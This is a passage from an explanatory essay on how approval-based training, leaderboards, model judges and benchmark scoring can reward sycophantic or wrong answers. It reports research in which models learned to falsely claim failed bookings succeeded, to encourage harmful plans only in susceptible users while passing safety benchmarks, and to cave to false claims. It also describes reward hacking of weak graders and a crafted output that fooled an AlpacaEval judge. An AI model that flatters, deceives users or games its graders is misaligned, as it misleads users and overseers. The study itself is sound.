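OpenAI published two explanations within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In the longer account, dated 2 May, OpenAI explains that GPT-4o learned from several reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

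OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, which suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model.

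The user trial was a poor check on this problem because it measured users' approval, which the update had just added to the training reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery in the training data, they will do so in the trial too. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the trial results but did not depend on the same ratings.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. Neither account includes a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data rather than the other changes. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help when users later discover a mistake, as the shoppers in Liang and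 colleagues' experiment did, but many users never find out that an answer was wrong.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues had already simulated this kind of training in 2024. They started with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had trained to behave safely, and let it talk to language models playing users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, an algorithm that can learn from single ratings instead of paired comparisons, and repeated the process several times.

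The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, its ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should travel. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to use drugs, steal or become violent.

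In the therapy setting, all the simulated users at first rewarded this encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a majority of users who rewarded sound advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement. The minority's background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same pattern appeared when the descriptions did not present anyone as gullible, so the behaviour requires only some detectable difference between the users who reward harmful answers and those who do not.

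Such a model is hard to detect with general tests. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on a toxicity benchmark or on the sycophancy benchmarks that Sharma and colleagues had built. A developer would have to test it on conversations with the kind of user it had learned to treat differently.

The researchers' attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, improved benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful encouragement. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model trained on filtered data stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

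No real users took part, because repeatedly deploying a model that might learn to encourage drug use would be expensive and raise ethical problems. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of users whose ratings reward harm, if such a group exists and its messages identify it. It does not show how large that group is among real users, or how clearly their messages would identify them. The researchers also found harmful behaviour after similar training of Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to Llama.

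### Users' trust in agreeable advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*) that people rate agreeable advice more highly. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a person's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says, for example by telling someone who thinks they behaved badly that they did what was right for them.

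The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

| Type of message | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher than people |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
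| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | Not compared | 47% |

Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for Reddit was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. That rate was zero because the researchers selected posts on which the community had sided against the author. For general advice and harmful actions, the rates leave out answers that did not clearly take a side. On the advice questions, the median model took a side in only 885 cases.

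In three experiments with 2,405 people, the researchers tested how such answers affect readers. Some participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read a single reply. Another 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or criticised their actions. After these conversations, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where they were about the same whether the reply had a warm or neutral tone, and whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

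Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Training on any of these ratings would reward affirmation. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated the affirming and critical replies as about equally objective, so users may not notice the affirmation.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism, not from affirmation raising their ratings. The researchers also didn't establish who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so the live conversations show that the model influenced people's judgements, but not that it made those judgements wrong. The imagined dilemmas are stronger evidence of error, to the extent that Reddit's verdicts are right.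 All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers mostly measured intentions, not later behaviour.

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it more sycophantic, even if developers neither train on approval nor reward agreement directly. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes research in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made significantly more factual errors than the originals and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

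### Measurements in late 2026

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November, suggests that models still gave in to users in late 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave in on some questions, and some models ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

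Of the correct answers that models changed, about eight in ten changed at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any reason. This suggests that the fabricated evidence rarely caused the change. A model that reconsidered after seeing apparent evidence might be gullible without being sycophantic. The challenges also covered only correct answers, so any change counted as a failure. A model that never revised anything would have scored perfectly, although it would be useless to someone pointing out a real mistake.

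The two news accounts don't give the versions of the 15 models, so they don't show whether the newest systems resist better than older ones. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release from September 2026, lists its models, but they are old: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). When the researchers repeated false statements over long conversations, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so a user's answer depended on when they stopped asking.

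All seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. This is broadly consistent with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which found that training can amplify agreement most where a model is unsure, but the Arizona researchers did not test what training had contributed. In a separate test with increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when given a second chance. Changing an answer can therefore be the right response, so a good test of sycophancy has to challenge a model when it is wrong as well as when it is right.

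## What public vote leaderboards measure

Like users who give a chatbot a thumbs-up, people who vote on a public leaderboard seldom have a correct answer to check against, and they may hold the misconception that a good answer would correct. Leaderboards therefore measure how much voters approve of answers to the questions they choose to ask, and measure accuracy only as far as voters notice it.

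### From votes to ratings

Arena, the best-known leaderboard, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena for a time. A visitor compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". Arena reveals the names only after the vote, so a model can't win on its reputation. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes gives each model a strength β, which Arena multiplies by 400 / ln 10 to get a rating. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

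Ranking models on a leaderboard assumes that a single number can describe each one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Arena's votes don't quite fit this assumption, and links the misfit to how similar the compared models' answers are.

Ratings also depend on who visits and what they ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out that Arena's users lean towards software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. The mix of languages also changes. Russian grew from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, which would have helped a model with good Russian even if nobody had updated it.

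Developers have good reason to care about their Arena ratings, because Arena influences the press, the industry and academic research, and companies quote their scores when they launch a model. They can raise a model's rating by laying out its answers more attractively as well as by reducing its mistakes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that strategic voting can also move the rankings.

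### Adjusting for length, formatting and tone

By 2024 some of the rankings puzzled Arena's own researchers. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did surprisingly well, while Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of them suggested. That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adds the style of the two answers to the regression:

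P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ(u) is 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a probability. The four *z* terms are the differences between the answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, the researchers divide the difference by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). They then standardise each difference, so *z* = 1 means a lead of one standard deviation. The regression estimates the model strengths β and the style coefficients γ together from the votes.

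Suppose models A and B meet in 200 battles. In half of them, the answers are equally long and each model wins 50. In the other half, A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and A wins 56 to 44. Overall, A wins 106 battles to B's 94, which would put it 21 points ahead without style control. Adding a length term removes this lead, because the best fit then gives both models the same strength and sets the length coefficient γ to log(56/44), or 0.24.

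The result would be the same whether A padded its longer answers or needed the space to solve harder problems correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that written-out reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

Arena's real coefficient for length is close to the one in the example. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives coefficients of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning, while an answer that is one standard deviation higher in headers has a 50.7% chance.

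When Li and colleagues first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

The later analysis added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. Tone affected the votes, but emoji had almost no effect of their own, with a coefficient of −0.004. With both included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat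 neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Neutral answers, which Arena defined as calm, factual and straightforward, lost to every tone except mildly negative.

In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found that votes from a new kind of battle favoured the answer on the left, and added a term to subtract that advantage. This correction should remove only error, because an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality. Correcting for length and formatting is harder to justify, because they may be part of what makes an answer good.

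### Private tests and lucky scores

Singh and colleagues examined data from 2 million battles involving 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They found that developers could test several versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, then publish only the score of the version they chose to release. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

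Choosing the best of several scores overstates quality even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of a model with a true rating of 1300, and each score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single score averages 1300. If the developer submits two copies and publishes the higher score, there is a one in four chance that both are low and the published score is 1290. Otherwise it is 1310, so the average is 0.75 × 1310 + 0.25 × 1290 = 1305. With five copies, the average rises to 1309.4.

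After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the top score among 10 identical copies will be 15 points too high on average, and the top score among 27 will be 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself with two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

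Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap could be noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from noise. Arena also disputed the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues had estimated it by simulation, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary, and estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. The arithmetic above gives a similar figure, since the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points and the best of 50 identical copies would therefore score about 14 points too high.

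In practice, though, developers test variants that differ. By the earlier formula for regressional Goodhart, if the variants' true ratings vary as much as the errors do, half of the winner's lead is real on average, and new votes won't remove that half. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models, but "best" here means the models voters like most. If ten variants give the same facts and differ only in layout and tone, new votes will confirm that the winner is the most popular, but it will be no more accurate than the other nine.

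### Training on Arena's data

Testing also gives developers data. A company that serves its model through its own interface receives every prompt that Arena sends to it, but a company whose model runs on a third party's servers often has to rely on public data or request a 20% share. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total. Singh and colleagues' figure rises to 38.6% if "open" also includes models with public weights but restrictive licences or unpublished training data. Old prompts are useful partly because they recur: 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

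To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o chose between each version's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
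|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an automated judge rather than human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's Arena rating would rise. ArenaHard results do closely track Arena's rankings across models, but that correlation might weaken for a model trained on Arena data. It is also unclear why the judge preferred the new answers. The training may have taught the model to present answers more attractively, or to handle the kinds of requests that Arena's visitors make. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it would probably miss an improvement in handling those requests.

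### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta ran its private tests just before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, promoted the Maverick model by citing an "experimental chat version" whose Arena rating of 1417 put it in second place. People could not download that version. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

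In the battles, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then added Meta's released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Small differences in score can move a model many places, so the drop looks larger in ranks than in points.

Style control had moved the experimental version down only from second place to fifth. If most of its advantage came from style, much of that style must have been in features Arena wasn't measuring, such as tone. Its answers may also have been better in other ways. Neither Meta's announcement nor Arena's statement compares the accuracy of the two versions. The case therefore shows that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for voters, but not whether the tuning made its answers less accurate.

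The released version did better on other tests than its 32nd place suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the two lists cover different models.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. He attributed complaints about uneven quality to services that had not yet set up the models properly. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

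Arena has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer who wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These rules address switched models and lucky scores. But developers can still test several variants privately, and Arena still gives them conversation data from those tests, so they can keep selecting and training models for what voters like.

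### Style and quality in French votes

If style only distracts voters from quality, adjusting for it should make the ranking agree better with tests that don't use votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) checked this on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, using 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner. The votes covered 116 models.

Their fullest regression included formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and used the 127,092 votes for which they had every measurement. A one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to about 52.6%. The increase was 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary, which was measured in a way that depends little on length. The coefficient for bold text was larger than in Arena's analysis, but the two aren't directly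 comparable because the studies scaled the differences between answers differently.

Features that usually occur together are hard to separate. In the same set of votes, bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning before the researchers controlled for length and language. In the fullest model, it was associated with 16% higher odds when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% when they voted after several. Voters who have seen more of a model's work may rely less on its layout, but users decide for themselves whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

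The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's own live leaderboard in July 2026, which uses a simpler adjustment, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first. Expecting GPT-5.3 to do well is weak evidence that the adjusted ranking is better, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared each ranking with seven capability benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

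| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

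Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. None of the changes is statistically clear, and the comparisons cover only 10 to 38 models, so the study doesn't show that style control makes a ranking worse. GPT-5.3 isn't among the models matched to the Epoch index, the broadest benchmark, so its jump to first place hasn't been tested against that index.

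The results are still evidence against treating every effect of style as an error. As with corrections to reward models, subtracting the votes that go with formatting may remove real evidence of quality if stronger models organise their answers more clearly. Models that formatted more did tend to have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), but those ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation could equally reflect voters' taste for formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues propose showing voters the same content with randomly varied formatting, which would isolate the effect of layout. Until someone does that, they recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

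### Whether voters have become harder to please

A rating also depends on the voters' standards, which may change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for such a change in 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only battles between models that did not change during that period, such as dated versions and models with published weights.

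For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose for each of 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it did not occur only when Arena's interface changed.

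Chen and colleagues found that individual voters became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among those they could follow for at least a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "individuals" may have been several people sharing a connection. Voters may have raised their standards as they got used to better models, but they may also have started reading more closely. The data don't include the models' answers, so they can't show whether voters were rejecting more errors or just expecting more.

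Rankings were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, even as "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Rising standards therefore don't seem to have distorted Arena's ratings, which depend on comparisons between models. For the same reason, the ratings don't measure how often answers are good enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the platform hardly changed, at 20.6% compared with 19.4%.

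Developers who train on verdicts such as "acceptable" or "bad" face a bigger problem, because a label from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparison as a reference. They estimated each month's change in standards from votes on other models, and subtracting it reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

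## How automatic graders and benchmark scoring can reward wrong answers

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers do most of their testing, and much of their training, with automatic graders such as other language models, answer keys and programs that run tests. Some of these check correctness much better than a hurried rater can, but a model can still earn points from each of them with wrong or useless answers.

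### Language models as judges

A developer using a language model as a judge gives it a question, one or two answers and instructions, and asks for a score or a preference. In AlpacaEval, for example, a GPT-4-series judge compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a fixed reference model, and the share of comparisons won is the tested model's score. When a judge is used in training, its preferences replace human labels. Wang and colleagues note that the model being trained then inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, and can learn to cater to them.

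The main argument for model judges is that they agree with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which both picked a winner, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. But these figures measure agreement about preference, so they don't penalise a judge for making the same mistakes as the experts.

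The same researchers tested whether padding could fool a judge. They took answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. Better judges evidently resist crude padding, but they can still favour longer answers when the extra words add detail. On AlpacaEval, the reference model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when prompted to give more detail, and 22.9% of the time when prompted to be brief.

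*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for answer length using regression, as Arena's style control does. The published score is the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. This correction narrowed the range of the reference model's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

That higher correlation shows that the repaired score predicts votes better, not that it predicts accuracy better. Like style control, the repair doesn't separate padding from useful explanation, and it corrects only for length bias. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that returned the same text to every prompt. The text answered none of the questions, but its wording interfered with how the judge processed its own instructions, and it achieved a length-controlled win rate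 of 86.5%. The text was designed as an attack, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce one, but it does show that a response with no correct content can get a high score from a judge. The rewritten instructions that Wahi described were a milder case. An automated search found them without anyone planning an attack, and they raised a judge's pass rate by copying its vocabulary.

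Judges may also favour their own writing. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-4 and Claude v1 but had too little data to be sure. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text more reliably, the models' preference for it grew. On questions of fact, a judge and a model from the same family probably share misconceptions. If both evaluate `round(2.5)` as 3, the judge will mark the wrong answer as right, whatever its style.

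### Scores that make guessing pay

Scoring against an answer key removes the judge's taste from the score, but it can still encourage confident errors if "I don't know" earns no more credit than a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

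Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

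The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a test-taker should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold *t*. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

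Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60. On the other 40, the cautious model says it doesn't know, while the guessing model guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The guessing model ends up with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty per error | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
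| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Ordinary scoring puts the guesser ten points ahead of the other model, although both know the same amount and only the guesser gave 30 false answers.

The score also favours guessing when it is used as a training reward. If a model can't tell the questions in a large set apart, its guesses are right 20% of the time, and it can learn only whether to guess or abstain, then by the reweighting formula, training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of guessing by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If each error instead loses one point, a guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and training divides the odds of guessing by about 400.

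Kalai and colleagues argue that no amount of training can teach a model every arbitrary fact, such as people's birthdays, because these facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Letting the model look facts up helps, but when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards guessing over abstaining.

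They checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of eight of the nine.

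Separate tests for made-up facts already exist, but Kalai and colleagues consider them insufficient as long as the best-known benchmarks reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. One model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers, whereas with an unstated penalty developers would have to guess how cautious to make a model, and no single model would be best for every penalty. Some school and university entrance exams have long used stated penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

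The paper's argument shows what a model that maximises its score should do. It does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks, and the paper includes no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less. A laboratory could also train its models to abstain and accept the lower scores. When OpenAI announced the paper, it gave an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that counts declined answers separately. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, 26% incorrectly and declined the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

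Since then, at least one prominent benchmark has adopted a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. In its first results, only three models scored above zero. Its scoring follows the rule for a confidence threshold of 0.5, but it is a new test of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues had asked for changes to the established benchmarks, with a choice of thresholds.

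Models would also have to follow the stated thresholds. A model that declines the same third of questions at thresholds of 50% and 90% is abstaining but ignoring the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes this distinction in its study of how open models respond to stated scoring rules. Other researchers are working on incentives to abstain when confidence is low, as in *I-CALM* (2026), or on rewards that train models to report their confidence accurately. These projects can also depend on a model judge. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a second language model classifies each answer as an attempt, an abstention or a statement that the question cannot be answered. If that judge mistakes a heavily hedged guess for an abstention, the guess goes unpenalised.

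### Answers that a program can check

Verifiable rewards tie training in mathematics and programming more closely to correctness. A perfect checker always scores right answers 1 point higher than wrong ones, so by the covariance formula, accuracy cannot fall on the idealised path. Length, tone and flattery do not raise the score by themselves.

Training with checkable rewards can make a model more accurate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with checkable rewards, reliably counts letters by spelling out the word, and gets the correct answer of 1. The two models also differ in other ways, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

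A weak checker accepts some wrong answers. Suppose it passes every right program and a share *f* of wrong ones, and that the starting model solves a problem with probability *a*. Right and wrong programs that pass earn the same reward, so they keep their original odds. As optimisation gets stronger, the model stops writing programs that fail, and its accuracy approaches

a / (a + (1 − a) · f)

If *f* is 20% and the model starts at 40%, accuracy rises to 77%. If it starts at 2%, accuracy rises only to about 9%, and the other 91% of its programs are wrong but pass every test. Accuracy improves in both cases, but a developer who relies on the same tests can no longer detect any of the remaining errors. This may be part of what happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where the reward came from only two easy tests.

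Weak tests also distort published scores. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests in HumanEval, then a standard programming benchmark, 80-fold. Models' pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, and some models changed rank. More tests reduce *f*, but a specification usually includes requirements that no test covers. Wahi mentions a checker that runs the visible tests and ignores memory use and running time. The answer key can also be wrong. In one case he reports, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules.

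Graders that check only the final answer also ignore the explanation. Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding models this way can encourage them to guess an answer from irrelevant clues and then invent the reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a model can give a baseless argument and still get the full reward half the time. Readers who use the argument to decide whether to trust the answer are relying on text that the grader never assessed.

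### A legal reward without a correctness check

When a task is hard to check, a developer may be tempted to reward features that are easy to count. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this deliberately with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on 476 yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 after scaling. They instructed the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on whether the answer was right or whether the model gave one.

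| Result on 320 new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average number of jargon terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The fall in accuracy came from missing answers. It's unclear whether the model's legal judgement changed, because after training it answered only about 35 questions, too few to rule out chance. On a smaller set of questions, the model instead became less accurate on the ones it did answer.

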